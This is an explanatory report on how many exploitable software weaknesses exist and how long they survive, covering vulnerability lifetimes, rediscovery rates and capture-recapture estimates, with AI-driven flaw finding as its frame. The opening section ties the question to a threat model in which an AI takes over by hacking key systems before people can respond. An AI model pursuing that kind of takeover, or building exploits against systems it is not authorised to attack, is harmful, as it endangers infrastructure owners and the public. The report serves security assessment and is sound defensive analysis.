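# How Many Exploitable Weaknesses Digital Infrastructure Holds for a Capable AI Attacker

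## What counts as an exploitable weakness

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow, such as reading private files or running commands on another person's machine. Programs of any size contain mistakes, some of which are vulnerabilities. Because banks, hospitals, power companies and governments rely on much of the same software, one flaw in a popular component can expose a great many machines at once. Attackers look for these flaws to use them and defenders look for them to fix them, and for decades both depended on a fairly small number of skilled people. In 2026 AI systems began to find vulnerabilities by the thousand, which makes it more pressing to know how many usable weaknesses there are and how long they stay open. The answer matters for ordinary security and for judging the claim that an AI could suddenly take over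 by hacking key systems and seizing decisive control of them before people could respond.

### The life of one flaw

In a hypothetical case, a volunteer who maintains a free library for reading image files adds support for a new format in March 2019. The new code fails to check a number it reads from the file. Nothing goes wrong in testing, and the library ships in June. A phone maker builds it into its phones, a hospital uses it to display scans, and a small manufacturer puts it in printers.

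In February 2026 a security researcher reads the code and suspects that a malformed image could make the program overwrite its own memory. Her unchecked suspicion is a *candidate finding*. She writes privately to the maintainer, and once he reproduces the fault and accepts it, it becomes a *confirmed vulnerability*. In April he releases a corrected version, the *upstream fix*, with a public notice. The phones update themselves within a week. The hospital tests the new version until September, then installs it. The printer manufacturer has gone out of business, so its printers will keep the flaw for as long as they are in use.

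Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* divides the life of a flaw into six events: introduction, discovery, private exploitation, disclosure, public exploitation and the release of a fix. They need not come in that order, and some never happen. The image library's flaw was a case of what Rescorla called white-hat discovery, in which the finder has no interest in using the flaw and attackers learn of it only when the fix comes out. In black-hat discovery, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it quietly, perhaps with a few associates, until a victim notices. As a first approximation, Rescorla treated the damage done in that private period as the whole difference between the two cases. He expected break-ins to peak after disclosure in both, since many more attackers know of the flaw by then and many machines still lack the fix. He had no good data on how much damage attackers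 do in private.

The *exposure window* runs from when an attacker learns of a flaw to when the fix is installed on the target. If attackers first heard of the library's flaw in April, the window lasted a week for the phones and five months for the hospital, and it is still open for the printers. A figure for a flaw's lifetime is therefore hard to interpret unless the two events it spans are given. This flaw lasted almost seven years from release to discovery, and it will last much longer on some machines.

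### Bug, vulnerability, exploit, control

A *bug* is any mistake in a program, including one that is of no use to an attacker, such as the image library showing a red sky as orange. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, reserve the word *vulnerability* for weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

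In practice, it is hard to tell which bugs are exploitable. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Its developers write on the kernel documentation's *CVEs* page that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, often in ways that nobody can see when it is fixed. They deliberately err on the side of calling bugs security problems.

An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes work and can fail at several points, as Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) describe in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. An input that crashes a program may not give the attacker any way to develop an exploit. Even when it does, the exploit may be unreliable, and one that works every time in a laboratory may still fail against a hardened target.

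Even a reliable exploit may give an attacker far less than control of a system. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described an exploit that its model Mythos Preview had built for wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. Before the maintainers fixed the flaw, an attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and run a fake bank site that looked entirely genuine. But the attacker would still have needed customers to visit the fake site, and another way into the bank's own computers. Taking control of a well-defended system usually requires an *exploit chain*, a combination of several vulnerabilities and techniques.

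The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act distinguishes vulnerabilities in general from two narrower groups. An "exploitable vulnerability" is one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". An "actively exploited" vulnerability is one for which there is reliable evidence of malicious use, and manufacturers have had to report these since 11 September 2026.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has released no fix, usually because the maker does not know of it. Once a fix exists, a machine without it has a *known unpatched flaw*, which specialists often call an n-day. A *CVE identifier* (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue number for a publicly disclosed vulnerability. Hundreds of organisations, many of them software makers, are authorised to issue them. A *severity rating*, most often a score from 0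 to 10 on the CVSS scale, estimates how much harm a flaw could do, not how likely anyone is to use it. In *coordinated disclosure*, which the researcher above followed, the person who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. A *bug bounty* is a payment from a software maker to an outsider who reports a flaw.

### Slack depends on the attacker

*Exploitable slack* is the set of weaknesses that an attacker of given skill and budget could turn into access or control before anyone closes them. The definition is relative to the attacker because attackers differ enormously, and the European phrase about practical conditions doesn't specify whose conditions apply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, uses a five-step scale of attackers. The lowest step is one person with limited professional expertise,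 several days and $1,000. The fourth is a standard operation by a leading state agency, with about a hundred specialists, a year and $10 million. The highest is a thousand people with several years and $1 billion.

Suppose a mail server has twenty undiscovered vulnerabilities. One would cost a skilled human team $500 to find and build an exploit for, four would cost $50,000 each, ten would cost $1 million each, and five would cost $20 million each. The million-dollar flaws would each take the team three months, and the cheaper ones a few weeks at most. An AI would do all of this work in days at a hundredth of the price. For simplicity, every attacker starts with the cheapest flaws.

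| Attacker | Budget | Flaws within reach, no deadline | Flaws within reach if the owner replaces the server in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| State agency | $10 million | 14 | 5 |
| Frontier AI | $100,000 | 14 | 14 |

The code is the same in every row. The AI matches the agency on a hundredth of the budget, and the deadline reduces the agency's count by nine flaws without reducing the AI's. The hundredfold saving is invented, and a real AI might be unable to do some of this work at any price. Real attackers also cannot tell in advance which flaws are cheap. Whether a flaw is exploitable also depends on the setting. According to the Linux kernel documentation, any one system runs only a small part of the kernel's code, so many of the kernel's catalogued flaws are irrelevant to that system's users.

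### Where the slack lies

Part of the slack consists of flaws that nobody has found, like the one in the image library between 2019 and 2026. Researchers can't count these directly, so they have to infer the number from signs such as how often two people searching separately find the same flaw.

Other flaws have been found but not fixed. Attackers and intelligence agencies keep some of them private, and others have been reported to maintainers who have not yet released a fix. The second group has become large. According to Anthropic's public tally (2026), maintainers of open-source software had received 5,087 findings from its AI search by 2 November 2026, some of them possibly false alarms, and had released fixes for 629.

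Other weaknesses have fixes that the owners of particular machines have not installed. The hospital had such a weakness from April to September, and the printers have one permanently.

Other exploitable weaknesses involve no software flaw. An attacker may have a stolen password, find storage that an administrator left open by mistake, or talk an employee into granting access. The twenty experts whom RAND consulted rated exposed credentials and faulty configuration as feasible routes for attackers at every level of capability, including hobbyists. They were judging the theft of AI companies' research secrets, a narrower problem than attacks on infrastructure, but such routes also account for a large share of recorded break-ins. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, by abusing credentials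 in 22% and by phishing (deceptive messages) in 16%. Mandiant, a company that investigates intrusions, put exploitation higher, at 33% of the cases where it could identify the way in, with stolen credentials at 16%. The two firms see different victims, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. On either set of figures, attackers would still have many opportunities if software had no flaws.

The number of weaknesses a given attacker can use tomorrow equals the number today plus arrivals minus removals. A company with 300 usable weaknesses that gains 12 in a day and closes 9 has 303 the next morning. New flaws arrive as programmers write and change code, and the number added per unit of time is the *arrival rate*. Other weaknesses arrive when somebody connects a badly configured machine or reuses a password. An owner removes a weakness by installing a fix, changing the password or retiring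 the machine.

Finding a flaw does not remove it. After the researcher reported the library's flaw in February, it remained unfixed until the maintainer released a fix in April, which users then still had to install. Publishing a flaw can even give weak attackers more weaknesses to exploit, because a hobbyist can learn from the notice about a flaw he could never have found alone.

The number of exploitable weaknesses can also grow without any change to the code, if the attacker becomes more capable. The CVE Program allows for a similar case. When faster computers make an old encryption method insecure, the organisations that issue CVE identifiers may treat the result as a new vulnerability. A more capable AI model could have a similar effect on many programs at once.

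### Why CVE counts do not measure slack

The most easily available number in this field is the count of CVE identifiers. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, reported that CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The count covers only disclosed flaws, so its growth does not by itself show that software has become more dangerous. As ACM's *Assumptions and Vulnerabilities don't mix* (2020) points out, it gives no information about unreported flaws. It also leaves out stolen passwords. An entry stays in the catalogue after the last affected machine is fixed, so the total keeps rising even where the number of exploitable weaknesses is falling.

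The Linux kernel shows how much CVE counts depend on who assigns the identifiers. After its developers began assigning their own, they went from issuing none to ranking third among all issuers in 2024 and first in 2025, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman: Linux CVEs, more than you ever wanted to know*. In 2026, as the use of AI to search for flaws spread, the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release rose from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000, TechSpot (2026) reported. The kernel team normally assigns a CVE only after a fix has gone into a stable release, so its count is closer to the number of flaws repaired than to the number of exploitable weaknesses.

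Changes in how flaws are recorded also explain much of the recent growth elsewhere. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compares the first four months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, issued 4,313 identifiers, up from 785, partly because it was numbering old advisories that had never had one. VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that no other organisation has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Patchstack, which covers add-ons for the WordPress website software, fell from 3,219 to 1,828, but this does not mean that WordPress became nearly twice as safe.

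*Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), written by two people who had run vulnerability databases, describes how one researcher with a simple method caused a visible spike in reports of a whole class of flaws in August 2008. It also mentions a prominent finder of flaws in industrial control systems who had stopped publishing and was keeping the details private to benefit a new business. Those flaws are missing from the public count but still exist in the control systems. Databases also differ in what they count as one flaw, so one may give a single number to ten flaws that another numbers separately. Under the CVE Program's current rules, issuers ask whether each flaw can be fixed independently and use their own judgement in hard cases.

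Most catalogued flaws are also of little use to most attackers. Gamblin classed an entry as needing prompt action if it was on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited, or if EPSS, a statistical model, gave it more than a 10% chance of being exploited. Less than 1% of the new entries from GitHub and VulnCheck qualified. *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026), a message to a public security mailing list, reports a similar result. Alsawaf, an engineer at the Linux distributor CIQ, used a pipeline of Claude models to sort all 481 kernel CVEs published in the first three weeks of July 2026. Each stage was more thorough and more expensive than the last: 267 CVEs survived the first, 63 the second and 27 the third. The final report listed nine as serious, each only for particular set-ups, and none was an emergency for users in general. The sorting cost about $192. It relied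 on reading and arguing about code, with no attempt to build the exploits, and the later stages overturned some of the earlier verdicts.

These low shares may understate how many flaws an AI attacker could exploit. Gamblin's two signals reflect what human attackers have done so far, and people skip many flaws because exploiting them isn't worth the effort. An AI that works at a fraction of the cost might not skip them. Alsawaf also looked for combinations of the July flaws that could achieve what no single flaw could, and found none. But that check covered one batch from three weeks, and an attacker can combine any flaws still open on the target.

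## How long flaws survive before they are reported

A flaw's lifetime can mean two things. The *code lifetime* runs from when the flaw is written to when it is discovered, though researchers measure it up to the report or the fix because nobody publishes a record of private discoveries. The *secret lifetime* runs from when one party privately finds the flaw to when it becomes public.

The image library's flaw had a code lifetime of almost seven years, from March 2019 to February 2026, and a secret lifetime of two months. If an intelligence agency had found it in April 2021 and told nobody, the agency would have had almost five years to use it before the maintainer heard of it in February 2026. Code lifetimes give some idea of how many old flaws a program may have accumulated, while secret lifetimes show how long an attacker who finds a flaw can expect it to stay secret.

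### One private arsenal

It is hard to study how long zero-days stay secret, because people who hoard them rarely let outsiders count them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses information that a private research group, given the pseudonym BUSBY, shared with RAND on 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Another 20 to 30 exploits were too sensitive to include. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection served as a stand-in for what a well-equipped state might hold.

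Three analysts spent a week going through the exploit code and its documentation. For each exploit, they looked for the date when the group found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, then spent 30 to 45 minutes searching the web, mailing lists and vulnerability databases for signs that an outsider had disclosed the same flaw. A public mention counted even if its writer took the flaw for an ordinary bug. If an exploit relied on several vulnerabilities, its secret lifetime ended when any one of them became public.

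By March 2016, outsiders had made 75 of the 207 public, and 66 were still secret in software its makers maintained. Another 13 were in abandoned products, which will never get a fix. Programmers had removed 21 by rewriting the surrounding code, apparently without noticing them. BUSBY had disclosed eight, and the fate of 24 was uncertain. For the lifetime estimates, Ablon and Bogart used only the first two groups, and only the exploits with a recorded date of discovery. That left 127, of which 63 were public and 64 still secret.

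Nobody knows how long the 64 flaws that were still secret went on to last, but leaving them out would make lifetimes look far too short. The 63 disclosed flaws had stayed secret for only about 2.3 years on average, a rough estimate from the study's year-by-year counts. That average is low because a flaw that stays secret for fifteen years cannot become public within a fourteen-year study.

The solution was survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. If the records for a flaw end before it becomes public, the flaw counts for the time it was observed and then leaves the calculation without counting as a disclosure. Statisticians call such a case *censored*. In the first year after discovery, 26 of the 127 flaws became public and five were censored, which gives a survival rate of 79%. Ten of the remaining 96 became public in the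 second year, which lowers the rate to 71%, and the calculation repeats for each later year. The method assumes that the censored flaws would have become public at the same rate as the others.

In this analysis, half the flaws stayed secret for at least 5.07 years after BUSBY found them. The shortest-lived quarter became public within 1.51 years, and the longest-lived quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. The mean was 6.90 years, but the data end at ten years, when about a fifth of the flaws would still have been secret, so the mean depends on an assumption about how much longer those would last.

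The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 5.39 to 8.84 years. This interval expresses uncertainty about the average, but the study's summary wrongly presents it as the range in which any given exploit's lifetime is likely to fall. Under the study's model, fewer than one flaw in five would become public between those two ages.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to other arsenals. A quarter of BUSBY's exploits were for Microsoft products and almost a fifth for Linux, while another group might specialise in phones or industrial equipment. The group's skill probably mattered too. Nine of its exploits relied on flaws bought from outside researchers. Programmers removed two of these flaws by rewriting code, and the other seven became public at an average age of 521 days. The 6.9-year estimate excludes those seven because their discovery dates weren't recorded. Seven is a small sample,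 but if purchased flaws last a fifth as long as those the group found itself, a flaw's lifetime depends heavily on who finds it.

The exclusions bias the estimate in both directions. The exploits excluded as too sensitive were probably still secret, so leaving them out makes lifetimes look shorter. Leaving out the 21 flaws that disappeared in rewrites makes exploits seem to stay useful for longer. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that code changes end most of their exploits and that independent rediscovery is less common. A flaw removed this way may still be usable against machines that run the old version.

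### A constant yearly chance of disclosure

Ablon and Bogart estimated the mean time a flaw stays secret from the unfinished survival curve by assuming a constant *hazard*, meaning that a flaw which is still secret is as likely to become public in the coming year whether it is one year old or eight. Under that assumption, the mean is the total time under observation divided by the number of disclosures. The 127 exploits were observed for a total of about 435 years and 63 became public, so the mean is about 6.9 years, and the share of flaws still secret after *t* years is e^(−*t*/6.9). The hazard is the inverse of the mean, 0.145 a year, which gives a secret flaw about a 14% chance of becoming public within a year.

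| Years since private discovery | Still secret out of 100, constant hazard | Still secret out of 100, BUSBY's flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 79 |
| 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 3 | 65 | 63 |
| 5 | 48 | 50 |
| 8 | 31 | 33 |
| 10 | 23 | 20 |

The model fits well after the first two years. During those two years, more flaws became public than the model predicts, perhaps because some were easy to find and several people were already close to finding them. The last row is not very reliable because only three flaws were still under observation at the start of the tenth year.

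Because a flaw's chance of being exposed in any given year is constant, one that has been secret for five years will stay secret for another 6.9 years on average, the same as a new one. An attacker with an old zero-day therefore has little reason to hurry, as long as nobody starts searching harder. The chance of exposure reflects how many people were looking between 2002 and 2016 and what tools they had. More people or better tools would raise it.

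The same study found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of BUSBY's stockpile in a typical year. People often quote this figure beside the 6.9 years. The two figures measure different things, so they are consistent even though a yearly loss of 5.7% would imply a mean lifetime of around 17 years.

Much of the gap arises because the 5.7% figure covers 192 exploits, including many that the survival analysis left out. In a typical year, about 12% of the stockpile was flaws in abandoned products, 16% was flaws that a code rewrite had removed or would remove, and 17% was flaws whose fate was uncertain. By definition, none of these counted as found by an outsider, but all of them count in the total. Without them, the yearly rate would be roughly 11%, though this is approximate because the shares are medians over different years and do not add up exactly.

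Using the median over one-year windows lowers the 5.7% figure further, because a few years with many disclosures hardly affect a median, whereas the survival estimate counts every disclosure. The yearly rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. BUSBY also kept adding flaws to the stockpile. A flaw found in November made the stockpile larger but had only weeks to become public before the year-end count.

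For a particular flaw in maintained software, 14% is the better estimate of its chance of becoming public within a year. The 5.7% figure estimates how much of a mixed stockpile its owner will lose in a typical year. Both figures count only public disclosure, so if a second attacker had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the study would have recorded it as still secret.

### How old flaws are when someone reports them

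Code lifetimes are easier to study because open-source projects keep a record of every change. Some of the most careful data come from curl, a free tool and library for transferring data over the internet. Whenever the project confirms a vulnerability, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, searches the code's history for the change that introduced it. According to *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024), the median time from introduction to fix was 2,583 days, just over seven years, across the 161 vulnerabilities known by December 2024.

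By July 2025, the total number of reported curl vulnerabilities had reached 167. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg put their mean age at about eight years and the median at between six and seven. Twelve had been in the code for more than twenty years. In March 2026, posting as bagder, he announced a record 24.97 years for a flaw to go unnoticed. Curl's June release fixed an even older one. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that it dated from a version shipped on 22 March 2001 and was one of 18 flaws fixed in the release. People had found the 18 in a community effort that began after Anthropic's Mythos model found a single curl flaw in May.

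Curl is only one project, and older than most, so it may not be typical. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from eleven open-source projects. They measured each flaw's lifetime from the first change that contributed to it to the last upstream change that fixed it. The mean was about four years.

| Project | What it is | Mean code lifetime (years) | Median (years) |
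|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | the browser code behind Google Chrome | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | a web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | the core of an operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | a cryptography library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | a programming language for websites | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| tcpdump | a tool for inspecting network traffic | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All vulnerabilities | eleven projects | 4.1 | 3.0 |

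Alexopoulos and colleagues had reliable records of when 1,171 of the vulnerabilities entered the code. They estimated the dates for the rest from the fix and the history of the surrounding code, after testing this method on the known cases. The estimate for a single flaw was typically off by around two and a half years, which makes the method useless for dating individual flaws. But errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, and the average over all the known cases was off by only 117 days.

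A constant hazard also fits these data well, except for the very oldest flaws. Within a project, the kind of mistake made no clear difference to how long a flaw lasted. In a rougher check, *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that half of 3,663 flaws had stayed unfixed for more than a year. That is a weaker result than three years, but it also suggests flaws often outlast several rounds of development.

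The age of flaws when developers fixed them rose by an average of 43 days per calendar year. Alexopoulos and colleagues leaned towards the more pessimistic of two explanations, that new flaws were arriving about as fast as before while the code as a whole aged. If programmers had instead been adding fewer new flaws and gradually working through a backlog of old ones, young flaws should have become rarer among the fixes, but the mix of young and old kept the same basic shape.

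Encouragingly, they found that vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest of the code, and that in Chromium the difference was growing. Some old parts of a program may become safe with time. It is also possible that nobody looks at them closely, though the researchers thought this unlikely. But the curl record shows that a flaw can survive for a quarter of a century even in a closely watched project.

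### Only flaws that someone has found have an age

The two kinds of study appear to conflict. BUSBY's flaws stayed secret for a mean of 6.9 years after the group found them, and they had already been in the code for an unknown time. In the eleven projects, flaws spent an average of only about four years in the code in total. BUSBY's experts may have picked flaws that were unusually hard to find. The studies also differ in how they handle flaws that are not yet public. RAND could allow for BUSBY's secret flaws because the group could list them, but nobody has a list of the undiscovered flaws in the Linux kernel, so the four-year average leaves them out.

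Undiscovered flaws distort the record of recent code most. For each curl release, Stenberg counts the vulnerabilities it is now known to have contained. A release from late 2013 had 87. Recent releases have far fewer known vulnerabilities, and some of the improvement may be real, since the project tests its code much more than it used to. But the median flaw is about six years old when it is found, so half the flaws in a new release will still be undiscovered six years later. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg expects the counts for the last six to ten years to look different in another six to ten years.

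An intensive search for flaws can raise the average age of those reported while making the software safer. Suppose the maintainers of a twenty-year-old program normally fix ten flaws a year, with an average age of four years. One year, they also fix 40 flaws found by an AI search, averaging twelve years old, that earlier methods had missed. The average age of the flaws fixed that year rises to 10.4 years. This increase doesn't mean that security got worse, because the maintainers fixed 40 additional flaws that could have lasted for many more years.

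A sharp rise in the age of reported flaws suggests that the AI is finding flaws that earlier methods could not. If it only found the same kinds of flaw faster, the first batch would be about as old as usual and later batches would be younger. After the rise, ages should fall as the backlog shrinks and searchers catch new flaws soon after programmers write them.

An earlier advance in finding flaws was modern fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. It came into wide use on open-source software around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the age of memory-related flaws in the Linux kernel, which fuzzing is well suited to find, to surge and then drop. They saw neither, and the ages of these flaws followed much the same trend as the rest.

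One possible reason is that fuzzing kept improving. Researchers reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and some of the second batch were more than thirteen years old. If each new technique exposes more old flaws, the surge can last for years. The data also exclude thousands of bugs that fuzzing found but that never received a CVE identifier, many of which may have been young. AI search could produce a short surge or a long one, and finding very old flaws for years would not by itself show that it was failing to make software safer.

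The ages also depend on what counts as a vulnerability. In its early years, curl recorded only the most serious problems and quietly fixed many smaller ones as ordinary bugs. Later it became more willing to call a small problem a vulnerability, and in 2026 it began to reverse this. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 suspected vulnerabilities to the project in November. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as plain bugs, partly because they had raised their threshold for the lowest severity rating. Only the five will get an age in curl's statistics. If the share of trivial flaws differs between old and new code, a stricter threshold will change the average age even if searchers find the same flaws.

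### Whether lifetimes are falling in 2026

The age of curl's flaws when reported has not clearly fallen so far. The mean was about eight years in both July 2025 and March 2026. The median fell from around seven years to about six by mid-2025, but Stenberg thought it was too early to tell whether this was a trend. Very old flaws were still turning up after AI-assisted searching had become common, including the June 2026 flaw that dated from 2001.

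These averages would be slow to reflect a change in any case, because they cover every vulnerability in the project's history. If curl's maintainers added 20 two-year-old flaws to the 167 known in July 2025, the mean age would drop from 8 years to 7.4. The ages of flaws reported in a single year would respond faster, but a sudden search through old code would also affect them more.

A better test would group flaws by the year they were written and measure the share found within, say, twelve months. If AI search is shortening how long flaws survive, that share should be higher for flaws written in 2026 than for those written in 2016. But nobody knows the total number of flaws written in 2026. At curl's past rate of discovery, only half of them would be found by about 2032.

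## How often two searchers find the same flaw

A fix hurts an attacker only if the attacker has found the flaw or would have found it. Suppose a criminal group secretly knows of 20 flaws in a mail server, and the server's maintainers find and fix 100. Those fixes might cover 15 of the group's 20 if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, but only one if they rarely do, in which case the group could carry on almost as before.

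Overlap has to be very high to disarm such a group completely, because one working flaw may be all it needs. If the maintainers had a 75% chance of fixing each of the 20 flaws, independently of the others, they would fix all 20 only about 0.3% of the time. Even with a 95% chance for each flaw, they would miss at least one about 64% of the time.

Rescorla doubted that overlap was large enough to matter. He argued that a program holds far more flaws than anyone will find while it is in use, so a well-meaning researcher will rarely find one that an attacker would have found too. On that view, publishing a fix mostly tells attackers about flaws they would have missed, which they can then use against owners who are slow to install it. Ozment tested this argument in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) by looking for cases of *rediscovery*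 (also called *collision*), in which two or more parties independently find the same vulnerability.

### Four measurements

Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft's security bulletins credited outside finders for 182 flaws. In 14 cases, or 7.7%, two or three parties had found the flaw independently. Ozment confirmed this from their public reports or by writing to them. The true share was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and its bulletins named no finder for another 106 flaws. A second finder also usually had less than three months to come forward, since few people report a flaw after its fix is out.

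In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used a much larger set of records from Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, most of them for serious flaws. Their July 2017 version put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20%. After criticism, they checked the Chrome records by hand and found that many supposed duplicates came from Google's own automated testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Their October revision lowered the overall rate to 12.7% (340 of 2,679 flaws), with 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

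The study counted matches between Google's testing system and outsiders because attackers can use similar tools. For OpenSSL, it found only two matches among 57 flaws, or 3.5%, but the project kept poor records of duplicates. For example, a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a notorious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only the Google researcher.

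*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 31,000 reports about Firefox and Chromium, the code behind Chrome. In the versions that ordinary users run, 8.6% of Chromium's flaws and 9.3% of Firefox's had more than one independent finder. For flaws found only in development versions, the figures were 4.3% for Chromium and 12.4% for Firefox. Fewer people search those versions, and Chromium's developers fix flaws in them within 12 days on average, which leaves little time for a second report.

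The other widely quoted figure is RAND's 5.7% a year, which comes from BUSBY's private collection of exploits.

| Study | Flaws | What counts as a match | Time allowed | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Independent finders credited in a bulletin | Until the fix, usually under three months | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679, mostly serious, in four products | Reports by two different parties | Until the fix | 12.7% |
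| Atefi and colleagues | Flaws of all severities in released browsers | Reports by two different parties | Until the fix, on average 81 days for Chromium and 74 for Firefox | 8.6% and 9.3% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Exploits from one private group's collection of 207 | Public disclosure by any outsider | One year | 5.7% |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about time, because rediscovery doesn't happen at a steady pace. Atefi and colleagues found that the chance of someone else reporting the same flaw was roughly 1% on the first day after a report and had fallen to about 0.2% by the tenth, even for flaws still unfixed. They concluded that browsers contain a limited pool of flaws that are quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

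If the average pace of the first 81 days continued, people would rediscover about a third of the flaws in released versions of Chromium within a year. Extending the falling curve instead gives about 15%. This figure is rough because the curve describes only the first 100 days, but it is fairly close to BUSBY's experience with new flaws. Outsiders disclosed about 21% of the group's exploits for maintained software within a year of the group finding them. The 5.7% figure is lower largely because it covers the group's whole mixed stockpile.

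The gap is wider over shorter periods. CyberScoop reported that the RAND rate was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. Herr and colleagues found that 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws had a second report within three months. More than 60% of the rediscoveries they recorded in each product came in the first month.

Bug hunters may find the same flaws so quickly because they search the same places at the same time. Several of the Android duplicates were in Stagefright, a component for playing media files. It became famous in 2015, when a security company showed that an attacker could take over a phone with a single message. The publicity presumably led other people to examine the same code. Ozment had suggested other causes, including shared tools, a small amount of security-critical code, and the discovery of a new kind of flaw that everyone then looks for.

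The rate of duplicate discovery also depends on the kind of flaw. Bug hunters report whatever a company will accept, while BUSBY kept flaws that it could turn into working exploits. Figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues suggest that the worst flaws are less likely to be found by more than one searcher. Of the flaws in the top severity tier, 16.9% had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the second tier and 25.8% in the third. But Atefi and colleagues found that critical browser flaws were rediscovered more often than less severe ones, perhaps because higher rewards attract more searchers.

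None of the four studies directly measures the share of attackers' flaws that defenders find, which is what matters for defence. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. All 37 Chromium flaws affected released versions, compared with 79% of the flaws reported by outsiders, and a larger share of the 37 were of high severity. Memory-handling mistakes were the most common kind among the exploited flaws and were also common among the reported ones. Bug hunters and attackers were therefore looking for partly similar things, though 55 cases are too few to show how similar.

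RAND's data most closely resemble a real attacker's stock of flaws. The Shadow Brokers' leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency offers a smaller clue. Of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already been found in use by somebody else and fixed. Herr and colleagues mention this 20% rate but advise scepticism, because nobody outside the agency knows how much of its stock the five flaws made up or how typical they were.

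### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them and putting them back. If a tenth of the next catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method, called *capture-recapture*, can also estimate the number of flaws in software. If one team finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* are common to both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*.

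Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws, and 13 of them are the same. Team A has found 13% of team B's flaws, which suggests that it has found about 13% of all flaws. The estimated total is therefore 100 × 100 / 13, or about 770. The teams have found 187 different flaws between them, so nearly 600 remain. If they had 50 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 200, and 50 would remain.

An estimate based on a small overlap is uncertain. The teams that shared 13 flaws could easily have shared 8 or 18 by chance, which would have made the estimate 1,250 or about 560.

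The 12.7% from Herr and colleagues can't go straight into this formula, because they divided the number of flaws with duplicates by the number of different flaws. By that measure, two teams with 13 flaws in common out of 187 different ones have an overlap of only 7%. To reach 12.7%, they would need about 23 in common, and the estimated total would fall from 770 to around 440. The records also don't come from two teams making equal efforts. Atefi and colleagues counted 1,297 outside reporters for released versions of Chromium alone.

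A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 2,500 hard ones, and each team has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. Each team finds about 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. They share about 25 of the easy flaws but only one of the hard ones, so the formula gives 100 × 100 / 26, or about 385, when the program has 2,600. If it also had 10,000 flaws that neither team could find, the estimate would still be 385.

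Rediscoveries of browser flaws decline quickly, so real software probably resembles this example. Capture-recapture is therefore more likely to give a minimum than the true total, at least when both teams search the same code in similar ways.

If the teams search different code, they find fewer of the same flaws and the estimate comes out too high. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects in two ways. Separate agents, each assigned a section of the code, found 21 vulnerabilities. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266. The two sets had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, which gives an estimated total of about 470.

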